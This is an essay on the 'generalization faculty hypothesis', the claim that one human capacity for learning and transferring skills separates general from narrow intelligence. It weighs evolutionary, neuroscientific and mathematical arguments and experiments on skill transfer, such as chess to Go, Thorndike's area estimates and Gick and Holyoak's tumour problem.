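# The generalization faculty hypothesis: whether one capacity for transferring skills separates general from narrow intelligence

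## What the hypothesis claims

The generalization faculty hypothesis is the claim that people have one general-purpose capacity that lets them become competent in almost any field, and that software has nothing like it. It is meant to explain why people can learn a wider range of skills than computer programs can. A person can learn chess, Go, driving and drawing, and will usually reach a decent standard in all four. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. It could not drive, and *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that it could not even play other board games, whether simpler ones such as checkers or harder ones such as Go. According to the hypothesis, forecasters who missed this difference between people and software expected human-like machines too soon.

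"Generalization faculty" is a descriptive label for that supposed capacity. Most authors call it "general intelligence", as Nate Soares does in *Four Background Claims*, a statement of premises from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He means a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across diverse domains, though he admits that this is not a formal definition. The clumsier label avoids confusion with two other uses of "general intelligence". Psychologists use the term for the general factor, or *g*, which captures the positive correlation between scores on different mental tests. Someone can accept that factor and still doubt that people have a generalization faculty. Engineers use the term in "artificial general intelligence", which refers to a kind of machine.

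"Generalization" also has a narrower meaning in psychology. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* proposes three mechanisms by which people apply what they know to a new situation after little experience: simple rules, similarity to objects they have met before, and abstract rules. Generalization in this sense concerns a single judgement, such as whether an unfamiliar animal is a dog, while the faculty in the hypothesis would have to work across whole fields.

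### Four claims in one argument

The argument contains four claims, and people who make it tend to assert them together:

1. Human adaptability rests on one capacity.
2. Software lacks that capacity.
3. This lack is the gap between narrow AI and general AI.
4. Forecasters were too optimistic about general AI because they overlooked the gap.

Engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or a small set of tasks, while general AI can learn or do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Any of the four claims can be false while others are true, and evidence about one often has little to do with another.

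Almost everyone accepts that people are adaptable, but whether this comes from one capacity is contested. Even Soares, who is sympathetic to the idea, expects general intelligence to consist of a number of cognitive faculties and their interactions. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and argue that general intelligence is "not a unified capacity" but the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They see no good reason to group the ability to pick out objects in a cluttered room with the ability to solve verbal puzzles, although both take intelligence. For the hypothesis to have any content, it must mean that the same machinery is central to chess, driving and drawing. Several mechanisms could still count as one capacity if they always operated together, but not merely because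 they were in the same head.

Another objection is that people are not general either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that evolution made important and poorly outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever and who loses to any good chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are probably right, but the hypothesis concerns the fields that people actually practise, judged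 by human standards, and there the contrast with Deep Blue remains. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things.

Whether software lacks the capacity depends on the software and the year. The claim is safe for Deep Blue but much less safe for chatbots, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe as more general than typical narrow AI and "arguably still considerably narrower than humans". The claim also changes its meaning if human adaptability has many sources. People would then lack the single capacity too, and software would instead have a list of separate shortfalls that engineers might remove one by one.

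The claim about the gap between narrow and general AI depends partly on how general AI is defined. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether the system must be able to *do* the tasks or to *learn* them. François Chollet's definition, based on how much skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses, is of the second kind. If general AI only has to do most of what people do, engineers might build it by adding and combining skills, with no central faculty. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, expected narrow AI to broaden in roughly this way. But if general AI has to learn what people learn, the gap is almost by definition a missing capacity to learn.

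Even then, a machine might also lack prior knowledge, which is what a learner already knows or expects before meeting a task. An adult who has never seen a Go board still knows what an opponent is, what taking turns means and why one would want to win. A machine without such knowledge could do badly even if it had an excellent capacity for learning. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the unexpected obstacle in AI had always been common sense, which seems to be at least as much a stock of knowledge as a faculty.

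The claim about forecasters is historical and causal, so it could be false even if the rest of the argument were true. It usually holds that forecasters committed what Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in real AI. People praised Deep Blue in this way, as the first step of an AI revolution. But *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, describes AI researchers as thinking in terms of general intelligence from the beginning of the field and being repeatedly disappointed. Researchers with that history thought generality would be easier to build than it was. That is a different mistake from overlooking it, and a person can make it while knowing that a chess program only plays chess.

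### Three accounts of a chess player who takes up Go

Suppose a strong club chess player decides to learn Go. Accounts of human adaptability disagree about what she brings to the new game.

On the transfer reading, skill gained in one field improves performance in another. Years of chess have made a player better at something that Go also requires, perhaps looking ahead or staying patient in a bad position, so she should reach a given standard in Go in fewer hours than a beginner who has never played chess. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates how learning might carry over with two newcomers to a town. One memorizes the route to each shop, and the other studies the map. The second may be slower on the familiar routes, but she can find her way to places she has never visited, and could even use what she knows to plan streets for another town. The transfer reading requires a good deal of human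 learning to be like studying the map.

How impressive it would be for a chess player to save time learning Go depends on how closely related the two games are. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as the transfer of skills between closely related domains, as when studying algebra improves someone's geometry. Far transfer is between loosely related domains, as if studying algebra improved someone's Chinese. They concede that some cases are ambiguous. Chess to Go looks fairly near, since both are two-player board games in which nothing is hidden, and chess to driving is certainly far. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* states the usual expectation that transfer occurs when two tasks share components, such as the same processing steps. If a chess player saved no time in Go, that would therefore be a serious problem for the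 transfer reading, but saving time would support it only mildly, because a faculty that covers almost every field needs far transfer and this would be near.

The common-learner reading also assumes a single capacity, but one that learns every skill while the skills themselves stay separate. A comment under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be intelligent by itself but would produce specialized modules for particular domains. On this reading, the chess player's thousands of games don't help her in Go. If she learned chess quickly, she should learn Go quickly too, because she is a fast learner, and this would be true even if she had never played chess.

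Software provides an example of this arrangement, which shows that it is at least coherent. Hernández-Orallo (2019) describes programs that learn Atari video games by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The programs have to relearn from scratch when a game changes slightly, yet the same technique works for a range of games.

On the many-tools view, adaptability comes from many partly general abilities working together, such as looking several moves ahead, recognizing shapes on a grid, remembering sequences, judging distances and keeping a hand steady, rather than from a single capacity. Go uses some of the same tools as chess, while driving uses mostly different ones. The chess player should therefore save time learning Go to the extent that chess has sharpened the shared tools, but should save little or no time learning to drive. She might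 well learn Go quickly and be hopeless at driving. Soares describes an extreme version of this view, in which people have only disparate special-purpose modules, and attributes versions of it to the economist Robin Hanson.

*There are only four skills*, a 2026 forum post presented as speculation, takes a mixed position. It combines general intelligence with four clusters of skill (design, technical, management and physical) and proposes that someone good at any task in a cluster can become expert at any other task in it within six months. The post does not assign board games to a cluster, but if chess and Go are both technical, a chess player should learn Go easily and have no head start in dancing.

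### Measuring what carries over

These accounts disagree about hours, and hours can be counted. The natural measure is the share of a beginner's learning time that training in another field saves:

savings = (*B* − *T*) / *B*

*B* is the number of hours a beginner needs to reach a fixed standard, and *T* is the number needed by someone with training elsewhere. In an invented example, the standard is beating a certain Go program in half of one's games. If beginners need 300 hours and chess players who are otherwise like them need 240, the savings are 60 hours out of 300, or 20 per cent. Savings of zero would mean that chess had not helped, and negative savings would mean that chess habits had slowed the learning of Go.

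Hermann Ebbinghaus used an early form of this measure in 1885 to study forgetting. He timed how long he took to learn a list of nonsense syllables and how much less time he took to relearn it later (Murre and Chessa, 2022, *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*). Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide written for the US Air Force, applies the same formula to pilots. If students without simulator training need ten hours in the aircraft and students with it need five, the transfer is 50 per cent.

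Payne also gives a second measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, because the percentage doesn't account for the time spent on the earlier training. The ratio divides the hours saved by the hours spent on that training. If five hours in the simulator save five in the air, the ratio is 1. In the invented Go example, if the players had spent 1,000 hours on chess, the 60 hours they saved would give a ratio of 0.06, or less than four minutes of Go for each hour of chess. Savings of 20 per cent would be evidence of transfer, but learning chess just to save time on Go would take far longer than it saved.

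The percentage depends on the standard learners are trying to reach. Suppose that chess gives them a fixed head start worth 60 hours and no benefit afterwards. That saves 20 per cent of the time if beginners need 300 hours to reach the standard, but 2 per cent if they need 3,000. Murre and Chessa report a related criticism of Ebbinghaus's method, that savings scores can be compared in size only if learning proceeds at a steady rate.

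The other caution concerns learning to learn. Ebbinghaus spent a long time on practice lists before his experiments began, because people keep improving for a while just by getting used to the procedure. A chess player likewise knows how to study a game. She goes over her losses, works through problems and looks for stronger opponents. If those habits account for the 60 hours she saved, she has brought study habits to Go, not chess skill, and whether to call this transfer or an improvement in a common learner is a matter of taste. A comparison with violinists, who also know how to practise, would help. If they saved as many hours in Go as the chess players did, the savings would not be due to chess itself.

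Quick learning is easily mistaken for transfer when savings are measured against the wrong group. Suppose, in another invented example, that a woman who learned chess, driving and drawing quickly reaches the Go standard in 100 hours, while ordinary beginners need 300. Her savings against those beginners are 67 per cent, but the right comparison is with herself had she never learned chess. Since that comparison is impossible, a researcher has to find a group of equally quick people and teach chess to a random half of them before they all learn Go. If both halves then need 100 hours to learn Go, the savings from chess are zero. If the same happens between every other pair of fields, these people learn everything quickly, but nothing they learn speeds up anything else. That result would support a common learner and count against transfer.

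Comparisons involving real chess players can mislead in the same way, because nobody assigned the players to chess at random. Sala and Gobet (2017) note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess masters appear to be more intelligent than average. Some researchers have concluded from this that playing chess improves children's cognitive abilities, but the observation fits equally well with intelligent people being more likely to take up chess or stay with it.

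Zero savings would not by themselves rule out the many-tools view, because practice need not improve a tool that a person already has. A person who learns everything quickly would not rule it out either, since all her tools might happen to be good. Distinguishing many tools from a single learning capacity requires comparing how unevenly many people learn different skills. If there is a single capacity, how fast a person learns chess should be a good predictor of how fast she learns to drive and draw, once prior knowledge and interest are equal. If there are many tools, it should predict how fast she learns Go moderately well, but how fast she learns to park a car poorly.

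## Arguments for one general ability and for many partial ones

Most of the debate over whether there is one general capacity or many partial ones has relied on arguments from evolution, brain anatomy and mathematics, without measurements of learning time. These arguments apply to different versions of the hypothesis. Some count against transfer between skills but not against a single learning mechanism shared across them. Others refute only the extreme modular view that each mental tool works solely on the task it evolved for.

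### Skills that no ancestor needed

In MIRI's statement of premises, Soares finds it implausible that a collection of disparate modules could let people so readily master fields that were utterly foreign to their ancestors. The argument rests on the idea that natural selection can shape a mechanism for a task only if the task mattered to survival or reproduction over many generations. Nobody practised chemical engineering in the Stone Age, so nobody today inherits a mechanism for it, yet some people are good at it. On this view, they must be using something that evolved for other purposes and is general enough to work for chemical engineering too.

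A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2014 forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* turned this into a challenge. If building a specialist is usually the better way to get a job done, the commenter asked, why were people able to specialize in hundreds or thousands of fields before natural selection had produced a specialist species for any of them? Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialized, and that people are poor general intelligences by any absolute standard. For instance, they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated computing machine picked at random. The commenter answered that nothing with limited computing power could predict that. This seems right, and it means the test can't separate general minds from narrow ones.

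The argument from foreign fields defeats the extreme modular view, but it doesn't show that people rely on a single ability instead. Programming might draw on language, planning, memory for sequences and a sense of how another person could misread an instruction, all of which could have evolved separately and for other reasons. Some fields are also less foreign than they look. Driving a car is new, but it involves steering a moving body around obstacles, which is a very old skill. Another commenter under Armstrong's post suspects that people can learn a field only if it maps easily onto one of the mind's native ways of thinking. If so, people would look general to themselves because the fields they have invented are the ones that map well. The transfer reading, the common-learner reading and the many-tools view can all explain the example of the chemical engineer.

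Soares claims only that the several faculties he expects to find combine to make people much more versatile than chimpanzees. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of many tools could accept that claim. According to another forum post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation". This definition covers what a mind achieves, in how many fields and how efficiently, but doesn't specify how many mechanisms the mind uses.

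### Chimpanzees, time and culture

Soares's other evolutionary argument is that natural selection had little time to produce what sets people apart from less intelligent species. By his figures, the genus *Homo* diverged from other genera only 2.8 million years ago, and natural selection needs a long time to assemble anything complicated. The difference therefore can't be extremely complicated, and most of the building blocks must already have been in place. He suggests they may go back as far as the mouse-sized common ancestor of humans and dolphins, since dolphins also behave fairly intelligently. Engineers might then need only a short list of insights to build a general intelligence.

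One commenter under Armstrong's post understands Yudkowsky to argue that if a little understanding and planning is enough to achieve a lot, the first species to reach that level will develop technology while it is still not very bright on an absolute scale. Machines could then overtake it without extraordinary engineering.

The time limit restricts how much new design there can have been, but it leaves room for more than one change. Selection might have added one new capacity, enlarged many old ones, or made a handful of small changes that happened to work well together. If the building blocks were already present in the ancestors of chimpanzees, then chimpanzees presumably have them too, and the difference from people is one of degree. Nobody seems to know how large that difference is. A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog post *Irreducible Detail* wanted it expressed in bits or programmer-hours,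 but admitted to lacking the expertise to work it out.

Hanson himself favours the handful of small changes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear difference in its architecture. He adds that he would change his view if there were evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains. On this cultural account, people adapt largely by learning from others. A chess player who takes up Go, for example, can learn from books, teachers and a long record of earlier players' mistakes. Armstrong similarly says that human power took a long time to build up and depended on each generation adding to what earlier ones knew.

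The dates offer some support. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) dates modern *Homo sapiens* to between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago, and the extraordinary culture that distinguishes the species to the last 50,000 years. On those figures, people with more or less modern bodies lived for at least 50,000 years without most of the culture that now makes humans look so adaptable. A general faculty cannot have been sufficient to produce that culture, unless the faculty arrived late and left no mark on the skeleton.

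But culture only helps a creature that can absorb it, and a dog that grows up in a house full of books does not learn to read. So the cultural account of why people can do so many things still has to explain why they can learn almost anything that other people teach. The explanation might be a single capacity for learning from others, which would be a common learner of a social kind. It might also be language, imitation and an understanding of other people's intentions working together, which would be closer to many tools. Chiappe and MacDonald cite a comparison of primates by Reader and Laland (2002), in which social learning, tool use and the invention of new behaviour were all associated with a larger neocortex and striatum relative to the brainstem. That is some evidence that social learning doesn't evolve on its own, but it leaves open whether the three abilities share a mechanism.

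The cultural account is a stronger objection to the hypothesis's comparison between people and software. A person who can play chess, drive and draw has had years of help from other people, while Deep Blue's programmers helped it only with chess. Some of the difference in their range of skills therefore comes from the help they received, and would remain even if they were equally able to learn.

### A uniform cortex

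The main biological support for the common-learner reading comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Vernon Mountcastle discovered that the cortex has a simple structure that varies little between regions. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum post, extends this into a theory of the whole mind. It proposes that people inherit the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that learning produces everything else, including the specialized regions adults have for sight or speech.

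Part of the argument is about how much information genes can hold. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, the genome can specify every connection. The first visual area of a human brain alone contains about 200 million neurons, too many for the genome to list their connections one by one. It can instead specify a simple pattern and repeat it over a large area. Experience would then have to supply most of the differences between areas.

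In the best-known experiment, Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected the pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. This auditory cortex developed feature detectors characteristic of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as with the normal region. The post also describes a study of blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned their brains and found that they processed the echoes mainly in what would ordinarily be visual cortex.

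These results make it hard to believe that each patch of cortex comes with a fixed program for one task. But they show only that one patch can take over the work of another sense, which is much weaker than showing that a single capacity underlies chess, driving and drawing. The post also describes the cortex as only one of the brain's six main subsystems. Another, the cerebellum, specializes more in movement. A person might have a cortex that learns quickly and a cerebellum that doesn't, and so learn chess quickly but driving slowly, as the many-tools view would predict.

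Critics of the theory can point out that, as the post concedes, neuroscientists have found brain regions doing the same jobs in the same places in one person after another. This looks like strong evidence for inherited modules. The usual reply is that visual cortex handles vision because the optic nerve leads there, as it does in everyone. The ferret experiments show that this is at least part of the explanation.

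Face recognition is another disputed case. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes adults who, after damage to a particular brain region, can no longer tell faces apart but can still distinguish objects, and a much rarer condition in which the reverse happens. It adds that six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds are better with human faces. The post treats this narrowing as strong evidence against fully general mechanisms in perception. But a general learner that saw human faces every day and hardly ever saw a monkey would narrow in the same way. The evidence therefore counts against an all-purpose face recognizer that works regardless of experience, but not against a general learner that becomes specialized. The post also says that children recover from such damage far better than adults, which fits that kind of learner fairly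 well.

The same post distinguishes two theories of general intelligence. In the "compact" theory, a mind solves real-world problems with a general method that is not made up of narrower ones. In the "ensemble" theory, it combines many narrow methods. According to the post, someone who becomes better at predicting events in one field should reliably become better in others if general intelligence is compact, but will usually have to learn each field separately if it is an ensemble.

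This is a useful way to put the transfer reading, but the division can count as an ensemble what a supporter of the cortex theory would call a single capacity. The post allows an ensemble to create new narrow methods whenever it meets a new problem, and a system that can do that for any problem is a common learner. If practice in chess did nothing for a person's driving, that would therefore be evidence against the compact theory and the transfer reading, but not against the cortex theory.

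### What the tools might be

Hanson's case for many tools starts from the limits of theories. In *Irreducible Detail* he points out that the best theories in several sciences predict broad features of the world and also explain why the details will stay hard to discover. In finance, anybody who could easily forecast the price of a particular share would make a fortune, so few people can have such a method. In cryptography, there are so many possible codes, and so many ways of finding weaknesses in them, that no general technique could break them all, and code breakers have to know many specific things about codes.

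He thinks intelligence works the same way. Brains and ordinary software become smart mainly by having many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and using many of them on each task. The architecture that organizes the modules matters, but much less than having more and better modules. In the interview with AI Impacts, he applied this to insects, whose intelligence he sees largely as the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. He thought engineers in 2019 could not have reproduced all of it even if they had tried.

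The examples from finance and cryptography show that useful knowledge is mostly specific, which is a good reason to doubt the transfer reading. Someone who knows a thousand facts about codes has learned very little about ecosystems. But a single learning capacity might have acquired all those facts. To rule against a common learner, Hanson would have to show that people need different tools to *learn* about codes and about ecosystems. He says that most of what is known about intelligence points towards many modules, but his examples concern what there is to know, not how people learn it.

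In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a set of problems fixed in advance, from improvisational intelligence, which works out solutions to new ones. A desert ant has sophisticated dedicated intelligence. After wandering far across ground with few landmarks, it combines the directions and distances it has travelled and walks straight home. Cosmides and Tooby argue that people also have many dedicated programs, for acquiring grammar, choosing mates, avoiding bad food and finding their way.

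Cosmides and Tooby also accept that people have improvisational intelligence, which is most of what the generalization faculty hypothesis is meant to explain. But they reject the traditional explanation, that the mind is a blank slate with general-purpose circuits for learning and reasoning. A mind with many dedicated programs could also solve a wide range of problems, and each further program would widen the range. Many thinkers were therefore wrong to infer from the variety of human goals and methods that the underlying machinery must be free of specific content.

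A collection of programs still wouldn't improvise, and for improvisation they suggest two ingredients. One is bundling more and more specialized programs together. The other is what they call a scope syntax, a set of adaptations that control how temporary and local information interacts. Improvising depends on such information. For example, suppose a hunter notices that a river is low this week. He can use this to plan a crossing, but he will get into trouble if he remembers it as a permanent fact about the river. Some part of his mind has to keep track of when and where the fact holds.

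They present this as something that might have happened, and call the evolution of improvisational intelligence a profound puzzle. Their proposal could also be compatible with a single faculty. The bundle is clearly a set of many tools, but if every improvised solution, in any field, has to go through the same scope syntax, then the same machinery is central to chess, driving and drawing, as it must be for the hypothesis to hold.

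Chiappe and MacDonald want to give general mechanisms a much larger role. They quote Cosmides and Tooby's remark that jacks of all trades are "masters of none" and argue that it gets human evolution wrong. Evolutionary psychologists usually hold that adaptations arise only in response to conditions that recur over many generations. A new problem has no such history, so no module can have evolved to solve it, yet people routinely solve new problems. Chiappe and MacDonald credit this to analogical reasoning and to the executive functions of working memory, which let people deliberately hold information in mind and manipulate it. These mechanisms combine information from various modules in ways for which none of the modules evolved.

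Cosmides and Tooby object that a general problem solver without built-in goals can't tell which of infinitely many problems to work on, or when it has solved one. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the frame problem. Chiappe and MacDonald agree that a blank slate couldn't solve it, but propose that evolved motives do. A hungry child can cry for a parent, stumble on some food, copy an older child or make an elaborate plan, and she knows she has succeeded when her hunger ends. Because hunger sets the goal but not the method, natural selection can favour any mechanism that finds food, however general it is.

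This deals with how the child chooses goals. Choosing the means is harder, because she must still work out which of the many things she knows are relevant to getting food. Chiappe and MacDonald say the motive directs her attention, for example to how she found food before. But past successes help least when the problem is new, which is the case general mechanisms are supposed to handle.

Chiappe and MacDonald draw their evidence from climate and from animals. Pollen records show that Europe alternated repeatedly and irregularly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, sometimes within decades, and the largest increases in brain size coincided with the largest swings. A flexible mind would have been valuable in such changeable conditions, but so would a larger collection of tools. They also discuss ravens that Heinrich (2000) tested by hanging meat from a perch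 on long strings. Some of the birds got the meat by repeatedly pulling up a length of string with the beak and holding it down with a foot. They did this soon after first seeing the problem, without gradual trial and error. Chiappe and MacDonald grant that each movement may be innate and only the sequence new. If so, the ravens' behavior fits Cosmides and Tooby's view equally well, since a bundle of specialized programs would also produce new sequences of innate movements.

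The dispute about recurrence may be smaller than it looks. If the climate kept changing unpredictably for a million years, novelty was a recurring condition, and selection could have shaped adaptations to it under the existing definition of an adaptation. Cosmides and Tooby already define improvisational intelligence partly by its use of novel local conditions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of human thought depends on each kind of mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby attribute a very large share to dedicated programs, while Chiappe and MacDonald treat general mechanisms as central.

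If Chiappe and MacDonald are right, people have something like a common learner that works alongside many modules. That would not be enough to show that they have a single capacity for transferring skills. Two games can both depend on working memory even if practicing one doesn't make people better at the other, and at least one attempt to raise people's intelligence by training their working memory failed.

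### When a specialist beats a generalist

Even if a general ability is possible, building it might be wasteful. Armstrong explores this with a toy model in which a mind has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. He then supposes that three very different minds would take equal effort to build. He gives only their scores, from which the sums and products can be calculated.

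| Mind (social, spatial, scientific) | Sum of scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 45 | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 110 | 2,500 |

The specialized mind is two and a half times as powerful as the balanced one, so specializing is the better choice for anyone who wants the most power for a given effort.

The specialist would also win if power were the sum of the scores instead of their product, and more easily, by 110 to 30. Multiplication favours balance, because a very low score in one ability greatly lowers the product. Armstrong chose it as a concession to a commenter who had argued that a more general being would overpower one with a serious weakness.

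The model's result depends on the assumption that the two minds take equal effort to build, even though the specialist has 110 points in total and the balanced mind has 30. If every point took the same effort, the effort that built the specialist could instead build a balanced mind with scores of about 36.7 and a power of about 49,000, almost twenty times the specialist's. Armstrong suggests why some points might take less effort than others. Perhaps high social intelligence is fairly easy to build but depends on a delicate balance that adding spatial intelligence would upset. That is possible, but the model assumes it, so it can't be evidence that this is true.

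The specialist also needs some competence outside its speciality. If its two low scores were 3 instead of 5, its power would be 900, less than the balanced mind's. Armstrong therefore suggests that the most effective and dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind.

He also assumes that different minds are hard to join. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain yields (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone. If the joined mind kept the better score in each ability, it would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Adding a scientific specialist on the same terms would raise the power to a million, for the effort of three minds. If specialists were easy to connect, they would therefore form a formidable generalist with no general faculty. This applies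 the many-tools view to engineering, and whether it works depends largely on how well the tools can share information.

The model is about which machines are worth building, so it is relevant to the claim that general AI needs a missing faculty but hardly relevant to how people learn. Armstrong was still convinced that general intelligence is possible.

### No free lunch

Some critics think the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a general ability. According to this theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues take from Wolpert and Macready (1997), no single learning algorithm or optimization strategy works best for every problem.

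A small invented example shows why. A learner sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a third. A learner that always repeats the second digit is right in four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always guesses the opposite is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because each opening pair can be followed by 0 or 1 and a guess matches only one of them. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is therefore right half the time.

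Suppose that digits in the actual world tend to persist, so that the third matches the second three times out of four. The learner that predicts a repeat will be right 75 per cent of the time, and the one that predicts a switch 25 per cent. The theorem still holds, because in other possible worlds digits usually switch and the ranking is reversed. But a learner used only in the actual world loses nothing by doing badly in the others.

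The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best in every possible world, but allows one that is good at nearly everything people encounter in the actual world. Writers on both sides recognize this. Armstrong calls such theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment. Hanson says that his modules would fail in some possible universes but often work in the actual one, and the compact theory of general intelligence likewise covers only problems that arise in reality. Armstrong wonders, however, whether a stronger theorem might show that generalists do badly compared with specialists even in realistic environments.

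Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. This assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others, which is false on both the transfer reading and the common-learner reading. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How much structure chess, driving and drawing share is an empirical question that a theorem about all possible problems can't answer.

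### Two denials from 2026

Two papers from February 2026 reject the usual idea of general intelligence, for different reasons. *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, by Goldfeder and colleagues, denies that human intelligence is general. Co-author Yann LeCun said the same at a summit in India that month, arguing that people think of themselves as general only because they can't imagine problems beyond their own understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Even if he is right, the hypothesis could still hold, because it requires only that people be general by human standards.

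Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for AI, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that are beyond them. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They describe the brain as a system of systems and doubt that any single system could adapt as people do, so they favor a mechanism made of many partial abilities rather than one general one. But they still accept that people have the trait the hypothesis was meant to explain, though they don't call it general. They also think that a world model, which a system uses internally to predict and plan, would help it adapt to new tasks with little or no practice. If one such model served many fields, it would be a fairly good candidate for a mechanism of transfer.

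A learner can be fast at one task and slow at another, so any measure of overall speed depends on which tasks it includes and how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their measure to tasks that have utility, but say they have not yet precisely defined utility.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that no definition could settle the matter. They imagine dividing all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight, and combining a system's results into one score. A system might score 3.56, but an equally plausible choice of tasks and weights would give a very different number. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no correct way to reduce them to a single scale and no sharp break between narrow and general.

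Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue convincingly against a single scale of general intelligence, but a single mechanism could exist without such a scale. Ranking all-round athletes requires arbitrary choices about how much swimming should count against archery, yet the same heart and lungs contribute to nearly every sport. People might likewise have one learning capacity that contributes to every skill, even if ranking them by general intelligence made no sense. To deny this, Chilson and Schwitzgebel need evidence about how abilities correlate in actual people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people are predisposed to perform various specific intellectual operations and that these correlate poorly. The general factor in mental tests is evidence against Gardner's view, at least for the abilities that such tests measure.

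Their denial of a sharp break is a stronger objection to the claim that one missing capacity separates narrow AI from general AI. If generality comes in degrees along many dimensions, a machine might overtake people in some respects and remain far behind in others, without ever acquiring a new faculty.

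## Training trials in chess, music and art

Researchers can test the transfer reading by training people in one skill and checking whether they get better at another. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function Upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, did this with small skills, such as estimating areas by eye and marking words that contain both an *e* and an *s*. Later researchers have tried chess lessons, music lessons, video games and memory exercises, and have usually found that training improves the practised skill and similar ones, but little else.

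### Shared elements

In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they had become more accurate. Their guesses about triangles, circles and other shapes improved less, and for some people didn't improve at all.

Where the training did help with other shapes, people seemed to be using the same idea in the old task and the new one. A person might remember that a certain rectangle was 49 square centimetres and notice that a triangle looked about as big. Or she might have learned that she usually guessed too low, and so added a little to every guess. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the benefits of practice probably carry over only where two tasks share identical elements like these. They saw no reason to believe in a general power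 of observation that improves with use.

Even judging the areas of rectangles might not be a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. One such jump could be luck, with ten guesses at each size, but in four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth examined, jumps between neighbouring sizes were too common to reasonably put down to chance. Judging sizes by eye is part of drawing, so this is some evidence that an artist's skills can be very narrow.

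The theory is harder to refute than it looks, because almost anything can count as an "element". If a habit of correcting for one's own bias counts, two tasks can share an element even when they look nothing alike. A chess player who has learned to check for blunders before she moves could also check her tax return for mistakes before she posts it. The theory therefore allows far transfer but implies that it should be rare, since unrelated fields usually have little in common.

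### The general and the tumour

A shared element doesn't help someone who doesn't notice it. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour.

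Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and only a large force will set off the mines, so the general splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. Of 50 students who had read no story, 8 per cent found the matching solution to the tumour puzzle. Of 47 who had read the story and knew that it might help, 76 per cent did. The figure was 49 per cent in a group that read a different version, in which the general splits his army to put on an impressive parade and his problem is less like the doctor's.

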